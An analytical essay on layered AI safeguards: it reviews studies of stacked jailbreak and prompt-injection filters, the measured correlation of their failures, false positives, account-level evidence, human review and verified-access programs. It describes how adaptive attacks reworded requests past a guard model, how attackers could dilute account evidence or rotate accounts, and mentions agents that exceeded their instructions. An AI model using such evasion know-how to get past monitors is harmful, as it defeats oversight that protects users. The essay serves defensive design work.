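Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied attackers who do adapt. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023:

- a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text
- a statistic that flags unusual tokens
- a probe on one of the model's middle layers
- a probe on an early layer
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
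- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse
- a defense that runs several randomly altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer of the majority type, either refusal or compliance

The attack was an automated search that recombined framing sentences around each of 100 harmful requests, keeping the combinations most likely to make the model comply. It optimized its prompts for the specific safeguard in place. With no safeguard, it succeeded 74% of the time.

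Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that people tend to merge:

- **Same requests:** If the attacker can write a new prompt for each safeguard, do the same harmful requests get past both?
- **Same prompts:** If two safeguards see one prompt, do they both miss it? This is what the correlation formula describes.
- **Assembled stack:** How often does an attacker succeed against all the safeguards at once?

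Two filters can be vulnerable to the same request through different prompts. An attacker might get a recipe past a perplexity filter by asking in fluent English and past a guard model by asking in code. If the perplexity filter would block the coded prompt and the guard model would block the fluent one, neither prompt gets past both filters.

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which requests succeeded under different safeguards. Leaving out the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This is little evidence of a shared weakness, because the correlations were similar when there was no safeguard. Across three runs of the attack without one, the average correlation between runs was 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, far less than the control varied from run to run.

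Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and adjusting for this removed 71% of the correlation between the safeguards' failures. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the safeguards are independent, or that they fail together because of how they work. Without the adjustment, a designer might have rejected a pair of filters for a correlation that came mostly from the requests.

The researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, the token statistic blocked 7, and the perplexity filter and early-layer probe blocked none. The last two had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any attacks.

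Some of these safeguards would have looked strong in a simpler test. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of undisguised harmful requests, and the perplexity filter blocked every prompt with a computer-generated suffix.

### The assembled stack

The guard model stopped so much of this attack that the other six safeguards could add little. All seven safeguards together let through 2% of attacks and the guard model alone let through 3%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore tested the other six without the guard model. Together, those six let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the strongest of them alone. They also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

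Based on separate tests, the six safeguards together should have let the attack through on only 47% of requests, the share on which it had beaten each safeguard individually. The researchers attribute the gap between this figure and the actual result to interactions between safeguards, but I think the attack's own randomness could explain much of it. Two runs with no safeguard each succeeded 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.62, so by the formula only about 67% of requests would succeed in both, even though nothing was blocking the attack. Requiring success in six separate runs would lower the figure further. The gap is still a good reason not to estimate a stack's strength from separate tests, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards interfere with each other's ability to stop attacks.

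The researchers then tried an attack in which a language model uses the target's reply to rewrite its own prompt. This attack made about a thirtieth as many attempts per request and had only a 22% success rate against the undefended model, but the share of attacks that got past the guard model rose from 3% to 19%. The first attack had left recognizable jailbreak framing around the request, while the second reworded the request itself until the guard model classified it as harmless.

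The guard model made little measurable difference to this attack (19%, compared with 22% for no safeguard). An operator who had run only the first attack would have concluded that the guard model was the one layer worth keeping.

These results come from testing one stack, in one order, on 100 requests. The study covers only single-message jailbreaks, not prompt injections. A second target, Llama 2, was also a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and the attack succeeded against it too rarely to make most of the comparisons. The exact percentages are probably a poor guide to how a current commercial system with better-trained filters would perform. The control runs and the three separate questions are useful for any stack.

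### False positives add up

Every filter that can block an item by itself brings its own false positives. If n filters each flag a share f of harmless items, and their mistakes are independent, the stack flags

1 − (1 − f)^n

Seven filters, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together flag 6.8% of harmless items if their mistakes were independent. The total is lower when the filters tend to flag the same harmless items. Two 1% filters together flag 1.99% if their mistakes are independent and 1.4% if the correlation is 0.6. An ideal pair would therefore flag the same harmless items but miss different attacks.

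Alotaibi and Ahmed found many more mistaken refusals, partly because they used harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8 of these 100 prompts without any safeguards. It refused 60 with at least one of the safeguards when each was tested alone, and 83 with the full stack. Those 83 included 23 that it had not refused with any single safeguard. Two of the safeguards change how the model answers, so combining them can produce refusals that neither causes alone. The stack also refused 398 of 400 other harmless prompts, which were chosen to provoke mistaken refusals.

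A similar problem can severely impair an agent. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 65 single defenses and stacks against prompt injections, along with an undefended agent. The table compares two of the stacks.

| | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 80% | 13.3% | Not comparable |
| Two defenses | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% |
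| Four defenses | 5% | 0% | 8% |

The two-defense stack marks where outside text begins and ends, and limits which tools the agent can use. The four-defense stack marks and cleans text and checks proposed actions. The four-defense stack stopped every fixed attack, but the agent could hardly do anything with it in place. It was also no better than the two-defense stack against attacks written specifically to defeat it.

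Of the 38 harmless tasks that failed under the four defenses, the researchers traced 30 to interactions between the defenses. In a separate test, one defense added a marker to untrusted text, including the file number "3", and the agent then tried to open a nonexistent file with the marker in its name. Keeping a record of where cleaned text had come from repaired some of this damage. It raised task completion from 5% to 35%, and still none of the fixed attacks succeeded.

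Operators can also avoid false positives by requiring some filters to agree before blocking. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. They tried every possible rule for combining three defenses, from blocking when any one flags an attack to blocking only when all three do. The best rule could lie between these extremes, depending on how much weight they gave to security and usability. For example, an operator might let a reliable filter block alone but require two weaker ones to agree.

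### Which differences help

Filters are more likely to complement each other if a disguise that works on one doesn't help against the other. That makes it promising to check both what a text says and what an agent does. An attacker who wants to steal money can reword an injection in many ways but still has to get the agent to make a transfer. In tests by Chen and colleagues, pairs that combined a text defense with a control on tools or actions let through 1.7% of fixed attacks on average, compared with 7.1% for pairs of text defenses. Both kinds of pair disrupted harmless tasks by similar amounts.

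Rate limits are another control on behavior. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) found that a refusal filter stopped jailbreaks, while usage limits stopped excessive consumption and also cut off a multi-step data leak. Controls on behavior help less against a jailbreak that needs only one message, because the answer itself is the harm.

Checking both input and output forces an attacker to disguise the answer as well as the question. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested many such combinations against published jailbreaks. The table compares some of the results with those expected if the filters missed attacks independently. The percentages are the share of the original attack success that remained, averaged over several attacks, so the implied correlations are rough.

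| Combination | Predicted if independent | Measured | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters on the prompt | 9% | 13% | 0.20 |
| Two guard models on the answer and its prompt | 10% | 16% | 0.31 |
| A two-filter input stack and a two-filter output stack | 3% | 5% | 0.18 |

These results are much more encouraging than Alotaibi and Ahmed's. Stacking filters clearly helped, although more attacks got through than if the filters' misses had been independent. Misses were least correlated when one filter checked the input and another checked the output, but two dissimilar filters on the prompt were almost as good. However, the attacks were chosen because they worked against models without filters, and nobody adapted them to these stacks.

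The larger stacks also flagged more harmless prompts. Luo and Han found that, on two newer models, their multi-stage combinations rejected 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts chosen to look risky. A pair of input filters rejected 1.2% and still cut attack success by 85% to 90%.

Reading activations as well as text can help, as Anthropic's combination of a probe with an external classifier suggests. But access to activations doesn't guarantee a useful filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed's early-layer probe distinguished two collections of harmless text better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so it was largely detecting topic or style. Their middle-layer probe did detect harm, until the attack was adapted to lower the probe's score.

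### Testing a layer before paying for it

A candidate filter's overall detection rate is a poor guide to how much it will add. Yang extended the text-matching rules with a set for cloud systems, which cut the number of dangerous actions the rules missed by about 20%. But when the rules were combined with three judges, the same dangerous actions got through with or without the new set, because the judges already caught everything it caught.

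The designer should instead run the existing stack, the candidate and the unprotected model on the same prompts, using the unprotected model to see which attacks would have worked without a filter. On Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but prevented almost no harm, because nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway. However, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that injections missed by two production detectors succeeded about as often as the ones they caught, so misses can also be serious.

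The useful measure of a candidate filter is how large a share it catches of the working attacks that the existing stack misses. Suppose the stack misses 100 of 2,000 working attacks, or 5%, and the candidate catches 30 of those 100. Adding the candidate raises the detection rate by 1.5 percentage points. If, out of 20,000 harmless items, it also flags 100 that the stack would have passed, the false positive rate rises by 0.5 points.

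The ratio between those gains is 3, so by the likelihood-ratio rule the candidate is worthwhile only if the cut-off is below 3. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the cut-off is below 3 only when attacks make up more than about 1 in 30,000 items. The benefit also has to cover the cost of running the filter. With only 100 missed attacks to test on, the candidate's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 40%.

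Lowering the existing filter's threshold may catch more attacks than adding a second filter, for the same increase in false positives. Moving PromptShield from its strict threshold to its loose one raised detection by about 33 points for each added point of false positives. A fair comparison would involve lowering the existing threshold until it added the same 0.5 points of false positives as the second filter, and checking which option caught more of the missed attacks.

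A candidate filter that passes these tests still needs to be tested in the full stack, with the filters in the order the operator plans to use. Testers should attack the stack with at least two different methods, because using only one would have hidden the guard model's weakness in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. They should also count how many harmless tasks users can still finish, because an agent that can't complete tasks will also resist many attacks.

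## Judging accounts over time and sending cases to people

A second filter often misses the same messages as the first, so checking more messages from the same account can reveal more than adding a filter. An attacker who gets one message past the filters may fail with the next. Operators can combine the evidence from all of an account's messages and ask people to judge the cases the filters can't settle.

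### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a filter flags 50% of an attacker's messages and 1% of an ordinary user's, and 1 account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 50, so after one flag the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is still only about 5%. An unflagged message has a likelihood ratio of 50 / 99, or about 0.5, which counts slightly in the user's favor. If the messages are independent, the operator can multiply these ratios or, more conveniently, add their logarithms.

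| Message | Flagged? | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | +3.91 | 3.91 |
| 2 | No | −0.68 | 3.23 |
| 3 | No | −0.68 | 2.55 |
| 4 | Yes | +3.91 | 6.46 |
| 5 | No | −0.68 | 5.77 |
| 6 | Yes | +3.91 | 9.69 |

The final total corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 16,000 and a 94% chance that the account is an attacker's.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed this kind of sequential test in the 1940s. The tester keeps adding evidence until the total crosses a bound, rather than deciding in advance how much to collect. If the operator acts at a likelihood ratio of 10,000 (a total of 9.21), at most 1 in 10,000 harmless accounts will ever cross the bound, however many messages they send. The attacker in this example crosses it after about seven messages on average.

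Wald's full test also has a lower bound, where the tester accepts that nothing is wrong and stops. Stopping suits a batch of factory goods better than an account, which someone can later steal or sell. An operator can instead keep watching and never let the total fall below zero, so that months of harmless chat don't offset a later attack. But the limit of 1 in 10,000 then no longer holds, because a long-lived account gets many chances to cross the upper bound.

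Messages are often not independent. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a user who switches back to the stronger model may trigger the same safeguards again because the original request is still in the conversation. The operator should count these repeated flags as roughly one piece of evidence.

The limit also assumes that every harmless user is like the average one. With these numbers, the total tends to rise for anyone whose messages get flagged more than about 15% of the time. A security tester with a 25% flag rate would cross the bound after twenty-odd messages without doing anything wrong. An attacker could keep the total drifting downward by sending three harmless messages for every attack.

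A high total is therefore a better reason to review an account than to close it automatically. It can also justify milder action. In the example, one flag raises the odds of an attack about fiftyfold, so the likelihood-ratio cut-off for the account's next message should be about a fiftieth of the usual one. Anthropic says it is working "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards, but doesn't say which signals or how heavily it weights them.

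### The race between success and a ban

Suppose each of an attacker's tries has a 1% chance of success (s) and a 50% chance of detection (d), and the operator closes the account at the first detection. If the two are independent, the chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

s / (s + d − s × d) = 0.01 / 0.505 ≈ 2%

An attacker with fifty such accounts has a 1 − 0.98^50, or about 63%, chance of succeeding on at least one of them.

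Bans force the attacker to open a new account about every two tries, but each try is as likely to succeed as before. Fifty accounts allow about 100 tries, which at 1% each give a 63% chance of at least one success, the same as 100 tries without bans. A success takes about fifty accounts on average. If accounts are free, replacing them takes little more than time. If each one needs a $20 subscription, a success costs about $1,000. If each one needs a different person's passport, few attackers could get fifty. An operator who can link the accounts, for example through a shared payment card, can also combine the evidence from them and close them together.

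Closing accounts at the first flag would make nearly two thirds of harmless users lose their accounts within 100 messages, at a false positive rate of 1% per message. Closing an account only when the evidence against it reaches Wald's bound protects these users, but it gives an attacker about seven tries per account instead of two. The attacker then succeeds on about 7% of accounts, and an attacker with fifty accounts succeeds on at least one about 97% of the time. A ban rule that is fair to users therefore can't make up for a weak filter when attackers can easily open new accounts.

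### When the account belongs to the victim

Adding up flags by account doesn't work for injections planted by third parties, because the account belongs to the victim. An agent that sorts job applications or reads a public inbox may encounter dozens of injections that its user didn't write. If those flags counted against the account, an attacker could get the user banned by emailing them injections.

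The attacker also has no account to lose, and one page can reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read a page and each has a 0.1% chance of following its instructions, the attacker can expect ten successes, even if the operator closes the readers' accounts.

The operator can instead add up evidence about the source, such as a web domain, an email sender or a repeated template. If several users' agents run into suspicious text on the same page, the operator can block that page for everyone. This works best against text that stays in one place. An attacker who writes a new email from a new address for each victim leaves little evidence to add up.

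A system can also use evidence from within a session to stop an agent without blaming its user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the coding agent's riskier actions. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the process.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, an agent would be wrongly blocked twenty times in about 5,000 harmless actions. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had dangerously exceeded its instructions. If its errors are independent, an agent that kept attempting such actions would have about a 43% chance of getting at least one through in its first three tries. The rule limits how long a hijacked agent can keep trying,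 but it may take effect too late to prevent the harm.

### How much people can review

A service that handled 10 million exchanges a day and flagged 0.05% of them, the rate in Anthropic's month-long trial, would produce 5,000 cases a day. If each reviewer could judge 100 cases a day, the operator would need 50 reviewers to keep up.

It actually needs more, because cases arrive unevenly. The standard formula for a single reviewer with randomly arriving cases is

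average wait = [share of time busy / (1 − share of time busy)] × average review time

If a review takes five minutes, the average wait is 20 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, an hour and a half at 95%, and more than eight hours at 99%. A larger team sharing one queue has shorter waits, but they still grow steeply near full capacity. An attacker whose account stays open can keep trying during the wait.

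Whether a case is worth reviewing depends on the chance that it is an attack, how good the reviewer is and what the review can prevent:

chance of an attack × chance the reviewer recognizes it × harm prevented > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs $5, stopping an attack prevents $1,000 of harm, and reviewers recognize 80% of attacks. A case is then worth reviewing if it has more than about a 0.6% chance of being an attack. This minimum applies to each case separately, so a queue where 5% of the cases are attacks can still contain thousands that are not worth reviewing.

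When there are more cases worth reviewing than reviewers can handle, the operator should rank them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) studied a similar shortage on social media. No threshold gave its automated detectors both high precision and high recall, partly because many of the highest-scoring posts were offensive but not hateful. But the detectors ranked posts well enough to direct reviewers to likely violations. In simulations, the platforms' reported staffing was too small to remove most hate speech. A larger team guided by these rankings could prevent most engagement with it, at a cost below the maximum regulatory fines. Attackers who study a filter would be harder to rank than people posting abuse.

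### Which cases to send

Ranking cases by filter score alone would fill the review queue with obvious attacks. Reviewers are more useful on cases where their judgment could change the decision, usually those near the threshold. If a filter assigns a 99.9% probability that a message is a copied jailbreak, a reviewer will rarely disagree, though someone should still check before the operator closes the account.

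Severe cases are worth reviewing even when an attack is unlikely. A 2% chance of preventing 10,000 units of harm prevents 200 units on average, while a 60% chance of preventing 10 units prevents only 6.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that could help with this ranking. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the last. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other scores, so severity scores need updating as other tools improve. A jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects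 the flaw.

Novel cases also belong near the top of the review queue, because one confirmed example can reveal a technique that the filter is missing elsewhere. To find them, an operator can look for messages that match no known template but resemble one another, or for accounts that suddenly stop triggering the filter after many blocks.

The queue should also include a random sample of unflagged traffic, which the operator already needs for audits that estimate attack rates. This sample needs reserved places in the queue, because ranking by expected harm would put its cases below almost any flagged case.

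### Why reviewers miss rare attacks

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.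 The radiologists knew they were in a study when they read in the laboratory, which could explain some of the difference, but the result matches the earlier experiments.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but they remained about as good at telling targets from other items. In filter terms, they raised their threshold and stayed on the same ROC curve. The true shift may be smaller than the paper's average, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

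Under the likelihood-ratio rule, the threshold should be higher when attacks are rare, provided the harm from each type of error stays the same. But reviewers seem to make this adjustment without being asked, and the higher threshold may not suit an operator for whom a miss would be catastrophic.

How often people miss a target depends on how rare its type is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who mostly see familiar jailbreaks may therefore be more likely to miss a new kind.

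Asking several people to vote doesn't always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. If each person has a chance p of being right and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

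p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The majority's accuracy is higher than p only if p is above one half. At p = 0.4, the majority is right 35% of the time.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform, where they found a better way to combine judgments. They asked some participants for the probability that a cell was cancerous, then used cells with known answers to correct the probabilities:

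corrected log-odds = α × stated log-odds + β

Here α corrects for too much or too little confidence, and β corrects for leaning toward one answer. With this correction applied to each person's answers and then to the group's average, groups missed about 9% of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of the others. Groups giving yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancerous cells. Operators could ask reviewers for probabilities too.

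These studies all used images. A reviewer reading a suspected jailbreak can reread it and check the surrounding conversation, so the effect may differ in size.

### Permission prompts

Security teams call it alert fatigue when analysts who see mostly false alarms stop examining them properly. Axelsson feared this would happen to the lone security officer in his scenario. Ordinary users have the same job when coding agents ask them to approve each command.

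Anthropic's account of how it built Auto Mode reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most commands are safe. If 1 in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. But many users were also avoiding the prompts. About half had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

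Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Auto Mode's classifier caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may reflect differences between people who saw many prompts and people who saw few.

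The human testers in this study were a very weak second layer. They caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would still have let 110 through, while interrupting the user at every prompt.

Anthropic had an interest in showing that its new default was safe, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. In an earlier post, Anthropic acknowledged that Auto Mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment suggests that few people do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

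People seem to look more carefully at less routine requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it asked them to approve but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections were probably about quality, not safety, but they show that users were reading the plans. An operator who wants useful approvals should ask for few of them, and for decisions the user has a reason to think about.

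### Seeding the queue with known attacks

Because real weapons are rare, airports insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener that the image was a test. An operator can similarly put known attacks into the review queue.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with students who searched for letters. In one experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O, and 80% of the inserted targets were the same letter. Detection of that letter in the real trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. False alarms stayed below 2%.

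If the same holds for text, a queue seeded only with published jailbreaks would mainly improve detection of published jailbreaks. The seeds should include new attacks from red-teaming and several kinds of disguise.

Other evidence on seeding is less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

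Seeding lets an operator measure what share of attacks reviewers catch, even if it doesn't make them better at catching them. Twenty seeds a day would give about 400 results in a month, enough to measure an 80% detection rate to within about 4 percentage points. The operator can then use that rate to decide which cases are worth reviewing. If reviewers recognized only 14% of attacks, about the rate in Anthropic's experiment, the minimum chance of an attack that justifies a review in the $5 example would rise from 0.6% to 3.6%.

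Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback when a reviewer misses a seed. But telling reviewers they were right each time they clear a harmless case could backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made people even less willing to report rare targets, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

### Retraining from confirmed cases

Once reviewers confirm a new attack, the operator can block close copies of it within minutes by matching the text. A lasting fix takes longer because the operator needs to write variations that use the same trick with other wording, languages and harmful requests, collect harmless messages that resemble them, and retrain the filter on both. A probe or small classifier can go through this cycle faster than a large guard model. Before release, the operator should test the new version on attacks left out of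 training, on older attacks and on ordinary traffic.

Anthropic went through a similar cycle with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that got past Auto Mode's classifier, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

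The new misses matter because the old version had caught far more attacks than it missed. If it missed 12% of attacks, losing 2% of the ones it caught would cancel almost a third of the gain. An operator who tested only on the newly reported attacks would not notice these losses. Anthropic doesn't report how the change affected false positives.

Operators can also get cases from outsiders. Anthropic takes reports of possible Fable 5 cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. Someone has to verify such reports before they become training data, since an attacker could submit mislabeled examples to weaken the filter.

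Retraining on reviewers' labels can pass their mistakes on to the filter. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the yes-or-no labels, which had missed 28% of cancerous cells, and the classifiers missed 24%. If reviewers keep dismissing a rare kind of attack, the filter can learn to miss it too, so the random sample and the probability correction help with training as well as review.

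### What the operator has to keep

Tracking an account over time requires storing only one number, a running total, but reviewers and anyone who handles an appeal also need the messages behind it. When attacks are rare, most of the conversations staff read will belong to innocent people.

An operator can reduce this intrusion by showing reviewers only the flagged passage at first and deleting dismissed cases quickly. But short retention helps patient attackers. Someone who sends one suspicious message every two months will never have more than one on record if the system deletes records after 30 days.

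Many businesses don't want the operator to keep their data, because their prompts contain confidential code or client information. Anthropic and OpenAI offer some customers "zero data retention", which makes later review difficult. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible organizations keep the records in cloud storage they control.

### Verified access

Knowing who sent a request helps when its text isn't enough to tell whether it is an attack. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, ask for the same exploits as criminals. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization. Verified-access programs check this in advance and give approved users looser filters.

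The likelihood-ratio rule shows why this can work. Suppose that 1 in 100 exploit requests from the public is an attack, compared with 1 in 10,000 from verified professionals, and that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive. The cut-off is then about 0.1 for the public and 10 for professionals. A request that attackers and defenders are equally likely to send has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the operator should block it for the public and allow it for professionals.

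Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026, has three tiers.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
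| Specialized | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users | None set |

Applicants for the Red Team tier need evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report, and Anthropic reviews Specialized applications in collaboration with the US government. Some activities, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, remain prohibited in every tier. Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees violations, which gives approved users a reason to follow the rules. Anthropic runs a similar program for life sciences organizations.

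OpenAI moved in the same direction in April. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described it as focusing less on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who uses them. In OpenAI's program, now called Daybreak, the Blue tier reduces refusals for defensive work on some models. The strongest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, usually require the Red tier, which is open only to organizations. Approved users have to turn on the looser filters, so their everyday requests can stay under the standard ones.

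Looser filters make a verified account more valuable to steal, and a thief would benefit from the low attack rate assumed for that account. Both companies therefore require strong account security. Anthropic requires organizations in its program to replace API keys at least every seven days. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The operator should also keep accumulating evidence about verified accounts and compare their activity with what is normal for security work.

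### The objections of those who must apply

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry post by a product engineer who asked Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. Claude Code found one with a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objects to waiting days for approval that may never come, handing over a passport or ID, and giving up exemptions from data retention. They point out that criminals can use open-weight models without asking anyone. The engineer eventually used one, GLM 5.3, to confirm the problem and check the fix.

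The complaint about waiting is fair even if Anthropic meets its two-day target, because the fix was so small. Verification suits people who do security work every week much better than developers who need it twice a year.

Anthropic has partly addressed privacy concerns. It says that an outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its systems. Anthropic says it can still view verification records when necessary, such as during an appeal. Organizations that already have a data retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work in the program. Everyone else has to accept retention, so a small company with confidential code may reasonably decide not to apply.

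The objection about criminals is the same one Bianco raised about refusals in general. In both cases, it is strongest for tasks that open-weight models can already do. An operator can partly answer it by letting unverified users do those tasks.

Verification can also lead to a stricter filter for honest people who don't apply, such as an engineer who needs help twice a year. Suppose 1% of exploit requests are attacks, and the professionals who send half of the harmless ones move into a verified program. The attack rate among the remaining requests nearly doubles, so the likelihood-ratio rule gives a cut-off about half as high.

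## Worked designs for four combinations of attack rate and skill

An operator can compare whole designs, including their filters, actions and review, by estimating the daily cost of each. The cheapest design depends on how common and how skilled the attackers are, and on what the guarded system is allowed to do. In some settings, the system's permissions matter more than the choice of filter.

### The combined cost

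The costs from the earlier sections fit into one formula:

cost per day = (false positives × cost of each) + sum over attacker types of (misses × harm of each) + compute + (reviews × cost of each)

Adding up the misses separately for each type of attacker keeps a few harmful expert attacks from disappearing into a good average.

*DATUM* (2026), a study of how reliably language models reason about space, uses a formula of the same form. People review everything its system flags, so each false positive adds one review. The paper varies the harm of a missed error from 1 to 200 times the cost of a review to see whether its preferred method still performs best. Filter operators need the same kind of test because most of their cost figures are guesses.

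Here is an invented example. A service handles a million messages a day and its staff can review 200. Filter A flags 1% of harmless messages, 90% of novice attacks and 20% of expert attacks. Filter B flags 0.1%, 95% and 60%. If their errors are independent and nearly all messages are harmless, the operator can choose among these results:

| Rule | False alarms per day | Novice attacks caught | Expert attacks caught |
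|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | 10 | 85.5% | 12% |
| A alone | 10,000 | 90% | 20% |
| B alone | 1,000 | 95% | 60% |
| Either can block | about 11,000 | 99.5% | 68% |

B is better than A on every measure, but suppose running B on all the traffic costs $1,000 a day and running A costs $10. If a message counts as flagged only when both flag it, A can go first, and B then reads only the 1% or so that A flags.

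The last row overstates detection because it assumes the two filters' misses are independent. If the correlation between their misses on expert attacks reached about 0.41, close to the 0.43 Yang measured between two Claude models, adding A to B would catch no more expert attacks than B alone. An operator should measure this correlation before counting on the extra 8 percentage points of expert detection.

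### Four settings and their cheapest designs

The next table gives invented costs for four settings. The harm figures are averages over all attacks that get past the filters, including those that then fail. The last column is the likelihood-ratio cut-off, which is calculated from the average harm of a miss and ignores compute.

| Setting | Attacks per day | Expert share | Harm per miss (novice / expert) | Cost of a false positive | Cut-off |
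|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal document summarizer | 10 | 1% | $10 / $100 | $0.50 | 4,600 |
| Public chatbot during a craze | 100,000 | 1% | $1 / $1 | $0.10 | 0.9 |
| Weapons misuse, or a targeted email agent | 10 | 50% | $1,000 / $30,000 | $0.10 | 0.6 |
| Public agent with money at stake | 10,000 | 50% | $100 / $100 | $1 | 1 |

The $30,000 for helping someone build a weapon is only a placeholder for a harm far larger than the others, since nobody can sensibly assign that harm a dollar value.

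With these costs, the formula gives the following daily totals. They exclude review, which costs $1,000 (200 reviews at $5 each) whichever filters run. The table omits A alone because it is never the cheapest option.

| Setting | No filter | Both must flag | B alone | Either can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document summarizer | $109 | $48 | $1,500 | $6,500 |
| Chatbot during a craze | $100,000 | $15,300 | $6,400 | $2,700 |
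| Weapons misuse or email agent | $155,000 | $133,000 | $61,000 | $50,000 |
| Agent with money | $1,000,000 | $513,000 | $227,000 | $174,000 |

The last table shows which option becomes cheapest when only one assumption changes. The expert share rises from 1% to 10% in the first two settings and falls from 50% to 5% in the other two.

| Setting | Original choice | A tenth of the attacks | Ten times the attacks | Changed expert share |
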